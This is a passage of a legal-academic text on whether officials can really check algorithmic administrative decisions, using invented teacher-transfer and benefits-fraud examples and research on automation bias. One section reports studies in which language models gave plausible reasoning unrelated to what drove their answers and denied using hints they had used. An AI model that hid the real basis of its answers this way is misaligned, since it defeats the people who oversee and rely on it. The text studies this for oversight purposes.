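6. Confirm or refute the output and record why, with the data, the program version and the official's own calculation.

The first three steps test the logic of the decision. Comparing it with the statute and looking for missing facts test its legitimacy.

Missing facts are the hardest to find. Carullo explains that if-then programming works only where the designers can list all the relevant conditions in advance and a machine can measure them. If they leave a condition out, the program cannot take it into account, and an official who looks only at the program's screen won't see it. To find it, the official has to read the file or hear from the affected person. The missing fact can also be a fault in the system itself. Nicotra and Varone describe cases in which an online platform malfunctioned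 and candidates were excluded from a public competition without any official looking at their situation or giving reasons.

### An invented example

Suppose three teachers compete for three posts, one each in Rome, Bari and Milan. All three prefer Rome, then Bari, then Milan, and the law lets the teacher with the most points choose first. The software sends one of them, teacher A, to Milan.

| Teacher | Points | Correct result | Software's result | Result if a clerk had typed 60 points for A |
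|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | Rome | Milan | Milan |
| B | 80 | Bari | Bari | Rome |
| C | 70 | Milan | Rome | Bari |

The official starts with A's application, which shows 90 points and Rome as first choice. The program received the same data, so a typing error did not cause its result. Under the applicable rule, the applicant with the highest score chooses first. The official recomputes the assignments and gets Rome for A, Bari for B and Milan for C. The software's result for A does not follow from the rule and the data, and it contradicts the statute, so the official can already refute it.

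The other two results point to the cause. Rome went to the teacher with the fewest points, as it would if the program sorted the scores from lowest to highest. If a clerk had instead typed 60 points for A, B would have gone to Rome and C to Bari. The official can now ask a programmer to check the line that sorts the scores.

B got the correct post by chance. An official who opened only B's file would work out the post again, get Bari as the program did, and confirm the output without learning that the program was faulty.

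Correcting A's assignment takes Rome away from C, who did nothing wrong and may have moved there already. A has a permanent job either way, which could be a reason to leave the assignments alone. The Lazio court reasoned much like this in 2016, when it rejected the Bari teachers' claim partly because the ministry had hired them all. Nicotra and Varone find this unconvincing and cite a 2018 ruling from Naples, where the judges held that an administration that lets candidates rank the available places has itself given value to their preferences.

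Now suppose a programmer has corrected the sorting instruction. A teaches in a support post, and the rules require support teachers to stay in that type of post for five years. A has served two, so the program excludes A and sends B to Rome and C to Bari. The official recomputes the result and gets the same answer, because the code applies the rule correctly.

A rule may be unlawful even if the software applies it correctly. The December 2019 case involved a similar problem. For the 2016 transfers, the law exempted other teachers from a requirement to stay three years in the same place, but nothing exempted support teachers from their five-year requirement. The Consiglio di Stato agreed with the Lazio court that this was unreasonable and treated support teachers unequally. An official who checked only whether the software followed its instructions would have confirmed every exclusion that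 resulted from the five-year requirement. A local official probably cannot rewrite national transfer rules, so refuting such a result would in practice mean referring it to the ministry.

### Who holds the documents

The official in the example had everything the check required. If a contractor wrote the software, the documents may be in several places.

| Task | What the official needs | Who is likely to hold it |
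|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the tests | Test cases, their results, and the document linking the law to the code | The contractor, unless the contract requires a copy |
| Confirming the data | The application, the original records, and a copy of what the program received | The public body, other public bodies, and whoever runs the servers |
| Identifying the rule | The source code and its version history | The contractor |
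| Recomputing the result | The full ranking, all preferences and the list of vacancies | The public body |
| Comparing with the law | The statute, ministerial orders, and the instructions to the contractor | The public body |
| Looking for missing facts | The full file and anything the affected person has submitted | The public body |
| Recording the outcome | The official's own calculation and reasons | The public body |

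Even the original records may be hard to get. Galetta and D'Ancona describe a fragmented system in which each Italian public body keeps its own databases. The law entitles other bodies to use these data free of charge when their work requires it, but by January 2024 only about a fifth of the registered bodies and service operators had joined the national data-sharing platform. An official who wants to confirm a teacher's years of service might have to write to another office and wait.

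Under the December judgment, the duty of transparency is owed to the public body as well as to citizens, so a ministry that cannot find out how its own program works has already failed in that duty, even if no one has complained. But if the body bought the software without a right to the source code, old versions and logs, the official depends on the contractor's cooperation to get them.

The contractor may offer a written description instead of the source code. Nicotra and Varone report that in the 2017 access case, the Lazio court did not accept instructions or a description of the logical steps as a substitute. An official has the same reason to want the code. A description sets out what the programmers intended, which may differ from what the code does. In the invented example, it would wrongly state that the teacher with the most points chooses first.

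In procurement, Galetta and D'Ancona read Article 30 of the Public Contracts Code as giving bidders a right to the source code and the documentation on how the system works. They also suggest that each authority needs an internal "algorithm manager" who can explain the system to bidders, and they argue that an official who can explain it can reasonably confirm or deny its decision. This doesn't quite follow, since a person can explain how a ranking works without looking at a particular bidder's case. It is more convincing to say that an official who cannot explain the rule cannot check whether the program applied it.

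Public bodies could avoid some of these difficulties by writing their own software. Primerano notes that US federal agencies largely develop their AI systems themselves, and that those short of money can also work with non-commercial partners or other administrations. Italy has chosen to outsource. Galetta and D'Ancona put the budget of Smarter Italy, its main programme for buying innovative technology, at more than €90 million. Public bodies face the same choice with simple rule-based programs, whose rules they usually know better than any supplier.

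### Volume, missing code and unreadable code

Even when officials have every document, there may be too many cases to check. Suppose that a transfer procedure produces 60,000 assignments and carefully checking each one takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take 10,000 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work for seventy officials. The ministry would lose much of the time it hoped to save by automating.

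With a ranking like the teachers', an official can test all the results at once. No teacher should prefer a vacant post, or a post that went to someone lower in the ranking, to the one they received. If no teacher does and there are no ties, the assignments are exactly those the rule produces. A simple program can search the whole list for such cases without anyone reading the original code. In the invented example, the search would show that A wanted Rome and that C, with fewer points, had it.

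The official must still choose the right list of posts. In the Bari case, an official who tested phase B alone might have found nothing wrong, because the better posts of phase C were not yet on the list. The April judgment treats the two phases as one procedure. Nobody established whether the bad results came from a coding error or from the order of the phases.

A procedure that nobody can explain may be legally defective even if its results are correct. In its April ruling, the Council dealt with Bari teachers who had proved individual breaches of the law, whereas in December it found that the defect in the 2016 transfers was the method itself, which was not transparent. Missing source code therefore creates a legal problem even where an official can verify every assignment from the outside. It also makes errors harder to repair. A union coordinator said that parts of the transfer software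 were missing. In that situation, an official can run invented cases through whatever still works, but learns only about those cases.

Many officials could not use the source code even if they had it. Carullo's claim that if-then code is readable applies to people with technical skills, and a legally trained official may have none. Such an official depends on a document that explains the code in legal terms. If the programmers wrote that document and misunderstood the statute, the official will compare the law with a faulty description of the program. Test cases can avoid this problem, because a lawyer can work out the right answers by hand while a programmer runs the same cases through the software.

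Primerano thinks public bodies need people with several kinds of expertise and warns against investing only in IT specialists. Article 14(3) of Law 132 requires administrations to train staff who use AI, but a program that only applies fixed rules may fall outside that law. The officials with the best chance of properly checking a decision may therefore have no specific right to training for it.

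### Checking a sample, or only the contested cases

A public body that makes tens of thousands of decisions may want to check only some of them. The Council did not have to decide in the teachers' cases whether checking only some decisions satisfies the non-exclusivity principle.

Several passages in the December judgment support it. Like the formula about checking and refuting, the judgment requires only that the body "be able to" carry out the check. It repeats the April ruling's approval of procedures that lead directly to the final decision when the criteria are objective. It also accepts that human action in setting up or controlling the tool may come before, during or after the processing. Galetta and D'Ancona likewise derive from the principle a duty to verify the algorithm in advance and keep testing it, so part of the human contribution would come before any individual case.

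The "human in the loop" definition in the same judgment supports the opposite conclusion. Sampling also does not solve the problem under Article 22 of the GDPR. If nobody looks at an affected person's case, that decision remains solely automated, even if officials carefully examined other people's cases, so the public body would still need one of the article's exceptions.

A random sample is more likely to catch a common fault than a rare one. If a fault affects one case in ten, the chance that a random sample of 100 will miss it is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 3 in 100,000. If it affects one case in a thousand, a sample of that size has about a 90% chance of missing it, and the official would have to check roughly 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of finding an example. With a rule-based system, officials can do better by choosing cases that cover every branch of the rules. Checking a handful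 of support teachers with less than five years' service would have exposed the exclusion rule, while a large random sample might have contained few of them.

Waiting for complaints takes less work but is less reliable. A can see that something went wrong only if the ministry publishes C's points and post. C has no reason to object. B might complain that C got Rome with fewer points, but an official who checked only whether B should have gone to Rome would correctly conclude that B should not have, and would dismiss the complaint without fixing the fault. Complaints can also take a long time to resolve. The Bari teachers received corrected posts almost three years after the original assignments, and only after a court order.

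Officials can also check every case in which the output may harm someone. Galetta and D'Ancona report that the Italian data protection authority has required this for software that selects taxpayers for possible fraud. Qualified staff must assess each selected taxpayer's overall position before summoning them. This concentrates officials' time on people who face a burden, but it will miss errors in a person's favour. It is also difficult to apply to a ranking of teachers, because a higher place for one means a lower place for another.

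A public body using a rule-based system that involves no discretion can reasonably argue that it satisfies the Council's principle without checking each decision beforehand. It would need to test the rules before use, check the results as a whole or through a well-chosen sample, and give an official the power to reopen any case. Relying on complaints alone is much harder to defend. If a complaint reveals a coding fault, the official has to correct the complainant's result and find everyone else who met the same condition, including those who never complained, because the program will have treated them all in the same way.

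## Why the same check can fail with machine-learning systems

The official who checked teacher A's assignment could refute it because anyone with the ranking, the preferences and the rule can work out the right post. Suppose the same official moves to a city's benefits office, where a machine-learning system has scored a claim 0.83 for risk of irregularity. The official has no rule to apply, and the file may contain nothing that clearly supports or contradicts the score.

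Some Italian administrative lawyers conclude from situations like this that the official's power to overrule the system is largely an illusion. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To refute an output for a reason, and not just at random, an official must either retrace how the system reached it or have independent grounds to doubt it.
2. A model fitted to data contains no legal rule that the official could retrace.
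3. The official often has no independent grounds.
4. In those cases, the power to refute the output exists only on paper.

The conclusion holds only in cases where the third premise is true. An official with a payslip that contradicts the score can refute the score without knowing anything about the model.

### The argument in Italian legal writing

Marchetti gives the fullest version of this argument, objecting that the courts treat all algorithms alike even though an official's ability to supervise an algorithm depends on its type. Marchetti illustrates this with two ways of automating university admissions.

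In the first, the computer multiplies each applicant's test result by five, their average school grade by six and a value for the difficulty of their school by three. It adds these up and admits the top 10%. The university may have chosen the weights badly, or a programmer may have entered them wrongly. But an official can say what counted and by how much, and can notice and correct a wrong result.

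In the second case, the system receives the same data plus the record of past admissions. It extracts further features of successful applicants from that record, such as sex, home region or ethnicity, and combines them in ways that even its programmers cannot follow. If the university mostly admitted men in the past, the system may favour men, even when the university now wants to admit more women. Neither the official nor the rejected applicants can find out why an application failed.

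Marchetti concludes that people can generally supervise only what they can understand. Even the designers of a machine-learning system cannot foresee how it will decide, so they cannot supervise or correct it. Having a human in the loop then becomes a less reliable guarantee, and lawyers have to ask whether such systems are compatible with public administration at all.

Marchetti argues that the problem remains even when the system only advises. A border system might combine a traveller's booking data with social media and flag the person for further inspection. Officers of Frontex, the EU's border agency, have about 12 seconds to decide whether to inspect a flagged traveller. In theory they can ignore the flag, but they have little chance of finding an error in it. A later appeal to a human would face the same difficulty, because the reviewer would need to replicate the algorithm's process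 to correct it.

Rossa's chapter in *Architetture giuridiche per la transizione digitale* (2026) argues that officials can take responsibility for a result only if they can verify it, which requires reconstructing the system's logical path, much as one looks for a mistake in a spreadsheet formula. A "black box", a model whose workings nobody fully knows, prevents this. Rossa proposes applying non-exclusivity together with transparency and non-discrimination. But a city could publish all its code and data and still be unable to explain why one claim scored 0.83.

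Galetta (2023), in *Human-stupidity-in-the-loop?*, reaches a similar conclusion from psychology. Officials find it hard to depart from an algorithm's result, so a decision that is formally theirs will really be the one the system suggested. Marchetti makes this point too, citing experiments on how strongly a machine's output sways people. However, the four-step argument concerns only a separate problem, that officials cannot tell when the system is wrong. Even an official willing to overrule it would not know which scores to reject.

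### How training sets the numbers

Carullo explains that a machine-learning system consists of source code, which is as readable as any other program's, and a model, which is a set of numerical parameters that people usually cannot interpret directly. Training sets these parameters by trial and error, using cases whose answers are already known.

A tiny invented model shows how this works. It uses two facts about a benefit claimant: how many times they have moved house in two years, and whether they reported their income late (1 for yes, 0 for no). Before training, the formula is:

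z = 0.1 × moves + 0.1 × late report − 1

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

The second line turns z into a number between 0 and 1. The first training case is a claimant who moved twice and reported late. Investigators found the claim irregular, so the right answer is 1, but the formula gives z = −0.7 and a score of 0.33, which is 0.67 too low. The training procedure raises each weight in proportion to this error and to its input. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on moves rises by 0.1 × 0.67 × 2, from 0.10 to 0.23. The weight on late reports rises to 0.17, and the constant goes from −1 to −0.93. The same claimant now scores 0.43, which is closer to 1. The procedure repeats this with thousands of cases until the errors stop shrinking.

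The weight given to moving house rose because one person who had moved twice also had an irregular claim, although nobody had decided that moving should count against a claimant. If the law makes the benefit depend on income and residence in the city, the number of moves is not a condition for receiving it, and "weight 0.23" would mean nothing in a statement of reasons. Palazzo, in *Intelligenza artificiale e scelte amministrative*, describes the general problem that such systems find correlations, whereas public authorities have to reason in terms of causes.

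Marchetti's first admissions system also uses weights, but the university chose them. Although five, six and three have no more legal meaning in themselves than 0.23, the university can explain why school grades count for more than the test, and a court can ask whether that is reasonable. The only explanation for 0.23 is that it fitted the past cases.

Anyone can read this small formula, but a large neural network is harder to interpret. It has millions or billions of parameters and combines its inputs in many layers, so a single parameter seldom corresponds to any recognisable fact. That makes the official's position worse, but the second premise does not depend on it, because even a model that people can read may contain no legal rule.

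### An invented example with 10,000 claims

Suppose the city receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are irregular. Its model correctly flags 90 of these and wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the other 9,900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| In order | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are right. The wrong flags outnumber the right ones because 99 times as many claims are in order as are irregular, so even a small error rate among the claims in order produces many mistakes. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that the system finds 90% of the irregular claims and classifies 95% of all claims correctly, although a program that flagged no claims would classify 99% correctly.

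The flags are still useful for deciding which files to open. Officials would have to examine about 9,000 files at random to find 90 irregular claims, but only 585 if they used the flags.

But the official cannot tell from the scores which 90 flags are right. Refusing every flagged claim would deprive 495 people of money they are entitled to. Ignoring every flag would be right 85% of the time, but the city would then pay all 90 irregular claims. If the scores are well calibrated, a higher score means a higher risk, which helps to rank the files but does not show whether a particular claimant has broken a rule.

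To find that out, the official has to examine the evidence. At two hours per file, the 585 flags would take 1,170 hours, or about eight months of one official's work. At 12 seconds per file, the time a Frontex officer has, the official would finish in under two hours.

A more accurate model would help, but more than half of its flags could still be wrong. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of the 9,900 claims that were in order, it would produce 99 wrong flags and 90 right ones. For nine in ten flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 10 of those 9,900 claims, or 0.1%.

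### Systems that keep learning

These figures hold only if the model stays the same after the city approves it, and a self-learning system keeps changing. The city may have measured a 5% rate of wrong flags in January, but the rate could be 3% or 8% by October. This gradual change, which engineers call *drift*, makes the approval test out of date and the official's experience less reliable. An official who has noticed that flags on students are usually wrong has a good reason to doubt the next one only while the model stays the same.

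A weak human check can make the drift worse. If the official confirms all 585 flags without investigating and the city records them all as irregular, the new training data will contain 495 false examples of irregular claims. The next adjustment will push the model towards repeating those mistakes. Galetta warns of a similar multiplier effect, in which a machine-learning system picks up errors in its data and produces largely unpredictable results. An experienced official might notice a wrong entry that the algorithm uses as if it were correct.

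The obvious remedy is to freeze the model between approvals. The city tests a version, uses it unchanged, keeps a copy, and tests any replacement before using it. An official or a court can then reproduce an old score exactly.

Freezing stops the parameters from drifting, but it doesn't give the official a legal rule to retrace. A frozen model also becomes outdated when circumstances change. If parliament raises the income limit in June, the model will keep scoring claims using patterns from the old law. Carullo requires the training cases to come under the same legal framework as the new case, a condition this model would no longer meet after the change. So although continuous learning makes the official's task harder, the original argument applies to frozen models too.

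### Human reasoning and simpler models

One reply is that human reasoning is opaque too. Nobody can inspect an official's brain, and people sometimes decide on a hunch and find the reasons later. The law tolerates this up to a point. Palazzo observes that a statement of reasons does not have to record every detail of how the authority reached its decision. Some courts and scholars nevertheless want more specific reasons for algorithmic decisions than for human ones.

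The reply answers the claim that control requires understanding every step inside the model, but it is less helpful to the official at the benefits office. An official who decides a claim personally has compared the evidence with the law, and a colleague or a judge can ask what the official relied on. When the official merely signs off a score, perhaps nobody has made that comparison. A bias in the model, like a coding mistake, can also affect all 10,000 claims, not just those one official handles.

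Another reply is that the city could use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow. For example, it could use past cases to develop a short scoring system that gives two points for a late income report and one for each move, and flags a case at four points. The official could then retrace every flag by hand.

Palazzo objects that full explainability requires a much simpler model, which would be less accurate. But a 2019 technical paper that Palazzo quotes makes the more cautious claim that simpler models "can sometimes" predict less well on complex data. A city should therefore test whether a simple model performs nearly as well before buying an opaque one.

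An interpretable model lets an official retrace the calculation, but it does not by itself justify counting house moves. To justify that, the city would have to adopt the points list as its own rule and defend it, as the university can defend its weights. The official could then check the results like those of any other rule-based system. Interpretable models can therefore avoid the illusion of control, but mainly because they let the city return to fixed rules.

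### Control over the training data

Carullo rejects the illusion argument more directly, arguing that a system trained on a public body's past decisions simply applies that body's precedents to new cases. On this view, the decision is the body's own if it chose the training data and holds the source code. Whether the official contributed anything constructive is then "poco rilevante" (of little relevance), provided the algorithm works correctly. In *Large Language Models for Transparent and Intelligible AI-Assisted Public Decision-Making* (2023), Carullo makes a similar claim and adds that the body must also control the knowledge base.

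This proviso assumes what the official's check is supposed to establish. Control over the data may determine who is responsible for the 495 wrong flags, but it does not help anyone find them.

Carullo does say that a public body should use such systems only if they are extremely reliable, and that a decision is unlawful if their reliability is not close to perfect. In the invented example, whether the model seems to meet this standard depends on which figure the city reports. The model is correct on 95% of all claims but only 15% of flagged ones. The second figure is the relevant one for someone investigated because of a flag.

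Carullo also wants the affected person to receive the source code, the training data and a list of the earlier cases that most influenced the decision. Because the training data may contain millions of cases, checking a sample by hand would achieve little, so designers would probably have to build in a function that identifies the influential cases.

This list could give the official grounds for doubt. For example, if a flag depends mainly on five old claims, and the claimant in four of them had hidden a partner's income, the official can argue that the precedents do not fit a new claimant who lives alone. Lawyers are used to distinguishing cases this way, and it requires no knowledge of the model's parameters. The approach works less well if the old decisions were biased, as in Marchetti's admissions example, because a biased precedent can look like a perfect match.

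### What explanation tools show

Suppliers can also provide tools that show which inputs mattered for a particular output. LIME, for example, makes small changes to the inputs, measures how the score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP takes the difference between the claimant's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. If the tool attributes most of a score to a late income report, the official knows which document to look at first.

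However, different tools can explain the same score differently, even when each calculates correctly. Suppose a model gives everyone 10 points, adds 60 for anyone who has moved recently, and ignores everything else. Half of all claimants have moved recently, so the average score is 40. A tenant who has moved recently scores 70, and the tool has to divide the 30 points above the average between moving and being a tenant.

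- One version of SHAP changes each fact separately. Turning the tenant into a homeowner has no effect on the score, so moving gets all 30 points.
- Another version asks how much each fact would change the score one expects. If four in five tenants have moved, learning that someone is a tenant raises the expected score from 40 to 58. The tool averages over the two orders in which one could learn the facts, and gives 21 points to moving and 9 to being a tenant.

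The first answer describes the formula, and the second also counts what one fact reveals about another. An official who didn't know this might write in one case that tenancy played no part and in another that it accounted for nearly a third of the difference. *GRANITE* (2026) makes the general point that explanations can disagree when inputs depend on each other, even if the model combines those inputs in a simple way.

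Explanation methods often disagree in practice. *XALIGN* (2026) recounts that data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues often met such disagreement in their work. Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods rank the inputs in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. *Position: Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026) cites an older benchmark in which many popular methods identified important inputs no better than chance.

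These results do not show that the tools are useless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that many comparisons involve methods that calculate different things, so "it would be strange if they agreed". It recommends speaking of real disagreement only after checking that the methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and treat missing inputs the same way. *XALIGN* treats disagreement as a source of information about the model. Both approaches are sensible for an engineer, but an official with 585 flagged files is unlikely to have the time or training to follow them.

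Even if the tools agreed more closely, their explanations could still depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could attribute them to substantially different inputs. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but models of different types often did not. If the city replaced a model built from decision trees with a neural network that flagged exactly the same 585 people, the reasons on the official's screen could change although nothing had changed for the claimants. The study also proposes a score that predicts when an explanation will remain stable, which could at least warn the official.

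Palazzo adds the legal objection that authorities may not replace the reasons for a decision with a later rationalisation. Italian courts also tend not to let them add reasons for a discretionary decision during a trial. A person who reconstructs the machine's reasons afterwards could also hide something unlawful or discriminatory in how it reached the result. The official can therefore use an explanation tool to decide where to look for evidence, but should not copy its output into the statement of reasons.

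### When a language model writes the reasons

Carullo suggests that the system could write the reasons for a decision. A system trained on millions of landscape assessments, for instance, can produce a reasoned assessment of a new building project in the style of the earlier ones. Carullo thinks this text could represent the logical path to the result, because the system applies the reasoning of the precedents.

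Research on large language models gives reason to doubt that this check works for them. Many of these models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The steps are *faithful* if they reflect what led to the answer. A common test is to ask the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer but the written steps never mention it, the steps leave out something that affected the answer.

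Models often fail this test. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments where reordering multiple-choice options changed the models' answers, while the models gave plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the order. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models invented derivations for answers they had been given as hints. Another 2025 study found that models corrected mistakes internally without correcting them in the text. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models denied seeing hints they had used. Models can also keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, according to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).

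Other findings are more favourable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence from 2025 that the written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three models designed for step-by-step reasoning were much more faithful than ordinary ones, although it covered only one kind of hint and one set of questions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) accepts that faithfulness is not guaranteed but suggests developers could train models to improve it.

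For now, an official cannot assume that well-written reasons are the real ones. A draft refusal might cite a claimant's income when the claimant's neighbourhood decided the result. But the official can still check whether the stated reasons are true and legally sufficient. If the draft puts June income at €1,600 and the limit is €1,500, a payslip can show whether the claimant was over the limit.

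This makes the lack of faithfulness less serious. A refusal can be correct even if the model did not reach it for the stated reasons, just as a judge may find a sound legal argument for a conclusion first reached by intuition. But the lack of faithfulness remains serious if the hidden cause was discriminatory. For example, the city might refuse claims from one neighbourhood for small breaches that it overlooks elsewhere, and every refusal would still cite a real breach.

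### Checking the result against the evidence

The best reply to the illusion argument is that officials don't have to understand a model if they can check its result another way, as with the payslip.

Rossa recounts a case in which this check worked. Judgment 3348/2025 of the regional administrative court in Milan concerned a school pupil who had been held back a year. The pupil's lawyer cited earlier rulings that were actually about planning law, building amnesties, reception centres and public employees' pay, and admitted finding them with AI search tools. The judges held that whoever signs a court document is responsible for its contents, however they produced it, and must verify what an AI system has found. They sent the judgment to the lawyers' professional body. Anyone could see that the rulings were irrelevant by reading them, without knowing how the AI tool had chosen them.

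Marchetti's conclusion that supervision becomes impossible is therefore too strong. At the benefits office, officials can decide each of the 585 flagged claims from the documents, without using the score. Palma (2022), in *Gli algoritmi dell'amministrazione pubblica e l'amministrazione pubblica degli algoritmi*, reads the Italian case law as requiring something like this. On this reading, the office may not simply adopt the algorithm's result as its final decision and must give its own reasons in fact and law.

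When the file contains no clear evidence either way, the outcome depends heavily on what the official must prove, even if the model and the official's knowledge of it stay the same. If the city refuses a claim unless the official can disprove the score, many of the 495 people with wrong flags will lose their benefit, because it is hard to prove that someone has done nothing irregular. If the official must find evidence of an irregularity before refusing, most of them will keep it.

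This reply has limits, because a border officer with 12 seconds cannot gather evidence, and no one can fully check a prediction, such as whether a person will reoffend, against existing documents. An official can examine the facts behind such a prediction and make a separate judgement, but cannot establish that the score is wrong.

Checking results one by one also reveals little about how the system selects people. Suppose tenants make up a third of claimants but receive 400 of the 585 flags. Even if officials decided every flagged claim correctly, tenants would still face far more investigations and delays than homeowners. No individual file would show this disparity, and an official who handled only a few dozen files might never notice it.

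Despite these replies, the argument holds in a narrower form. Officials can have effective control over a machine-learning system without being able to trace how it reached its output, as long as they have the evidence, time and authority to decide the case afresh. If they lack any of these and the output stands unless they disprove it, their power to refute it is only formal. Even with all three, they control only the decisions in the cases they review, not which cases the system selects for review.

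## What officials do when a machine makes a recommendation

An official may have the evidence, time and authority to decide a case afresh and still follow the machine's recommendation. Researchers usually measure how often this happens by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they take it. Lawyers worry most about automation bias, when people follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Green (2022) concluded in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people cannot reliably oversee the algorithms governments use. The evidence is more mixed than that, since people also ignore good advice and some public decision-makers often overrule their systems.

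Many of these studies used online workers or private-sector staff, so their results may not hold for public officials. Officials know their field better than online workers do, but they also have caseloads and superiors.

### Benefits advisers with a chatbot

The experiment closest to the benefits office tested advice from a language model. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP's rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group saw only the questions, while the others also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance,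 so they could control how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

| Share of the chatbot's suggestions that were right | Caseworkers | Their average score |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but its wrong suggestions made them less accurate. The researchers looked separately at 35 questions on which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. Without any suggestion, caseworkers got 38% of these right. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by about 18 percentage points. The fall was steepest on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the control group had answered correctly. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on these by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers probably would have answered correctly without it. Only four of the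 35 questions were easy, however, so the two-thirds figure is a rough estimate.

Caseworkers also rejected good advice. Those given a chatbot whose answers were all correct got only 65% of the hard questions right, though they would have scored 100% by copying it. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and think it comes from a lack of trust.

The caseworkers made both mistakes because they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. Years of experience were only weakly related to better scores.

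These caseworkers advise applicants, while the government staff who decide claims have more training on SNAP and cover fewer programmes. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, which put them in the position of an official who has no independent grounds to doubt an output. An official who could consult the rules might do better. About 37% of participants failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main results because real offices are also distracting.

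When using a chatbot is optional, staff may not open it at all. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* covers both the trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, during which use tended to decline. Nava, which built the chatbot, says this was partly because some staff checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the tool existed, while others thought they already knew the answer or preferred the programmes' official websites. An experiment that puts a suggestion beside every question therefore probably overstates the influence of an optional chatbot, and is a better guide to the influence of a fraud score that comes with every file.

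### How a score shifts a person's own estimate

Much of the older research concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It was the program in the *Loomis* case, which the Council of State mentioned in 2019.

In an experiment published that year, 225 US workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, predicted whether 40 real defendants from Florida would reoffend. A third of them saw only a short profile of each defendant. Another third also saw the COMPAS score. The rest saw the profile, the score and a warning that the program might be unfair to minorities, based on the warning the Wisconsin court had recommended. Seeing the score made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants were right 54.2% of the time without the score, 51.0% with it, and 53.5% with the score and the warning. COMPAS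 alone was right 65% of the time.

A second experiment by the same researchers showed that the score did influence people's ratings. They subtracted three points from the scores shown to one group and added three to those shown to the other, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. A defendant with a true score of 5 therefore appeared as a 2 or an 8. Participants who saw the lowered scores then rated the defendants 3.88 on average, while those who saw the raised scores rated the same defendants 5.96. On average across the defendants, the gap between the two groups' ratings was 57% of the gap between the scores they had seen.

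Psychologists call this *anchoring*. A person starts from a number they have just seen and adjusts too little. Anchoring can leave accuracy unchanged, as in the first experiment, because a score may pull some estimates towards the right answer and others away from it. An official can therefore sincerely report that their assessment was independent even though the score shifted it.

Professional experience does not reliably prevent anchoring. In a 2006 experiment, judges rolled rigged dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number proposed five months on average, while those who rolled a high number proposed eight. An official may well anchor on a risk score too, since it contains some information about the case, unlike a dice roll.

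Some evidence suggests that trained people do better with AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with a similar sample of the general public. The cadets had more accurate views of AI and were less prone to automation bias. The study treats training as a way to reduce that bias, but the academy also selects its cadets, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of training from those of selection. The results also indicate that making people less likely to follow bad advice does not necessarily make them more willing to accept good advice.

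### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow a machine's recommendation more readily when it matches what they already believe, a pattern called *selective adherence*. Three Dutch experiments tested for this and for automation bias. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

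In the first experiment, 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

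The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. Again, participants did not defer more to the algorithm, and this time they showed no selective adherence either. The researchers suggested that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because the study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. If so, the result may not last, or may not hold in countries without a similar scandal.

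These experiments tested for a narrow form of automation bias, in which people defer to a machine *more than to a human expert*. Someone who follows both uncritically would show no bias on this measure. It makes little difference to the person affected whether the official deferred because the advice came from an algorithm or would have deferred to any adviser.

Other evidence from officials suggests selective adherence. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), a study of Dutch police officers, found that they trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. This could be sensible, since two sources that agree are more likely to be right than one. But if the officer's judgement is prejudiced and the system learned from equally prejudiced decisions, their agreement adds no independent evidence.

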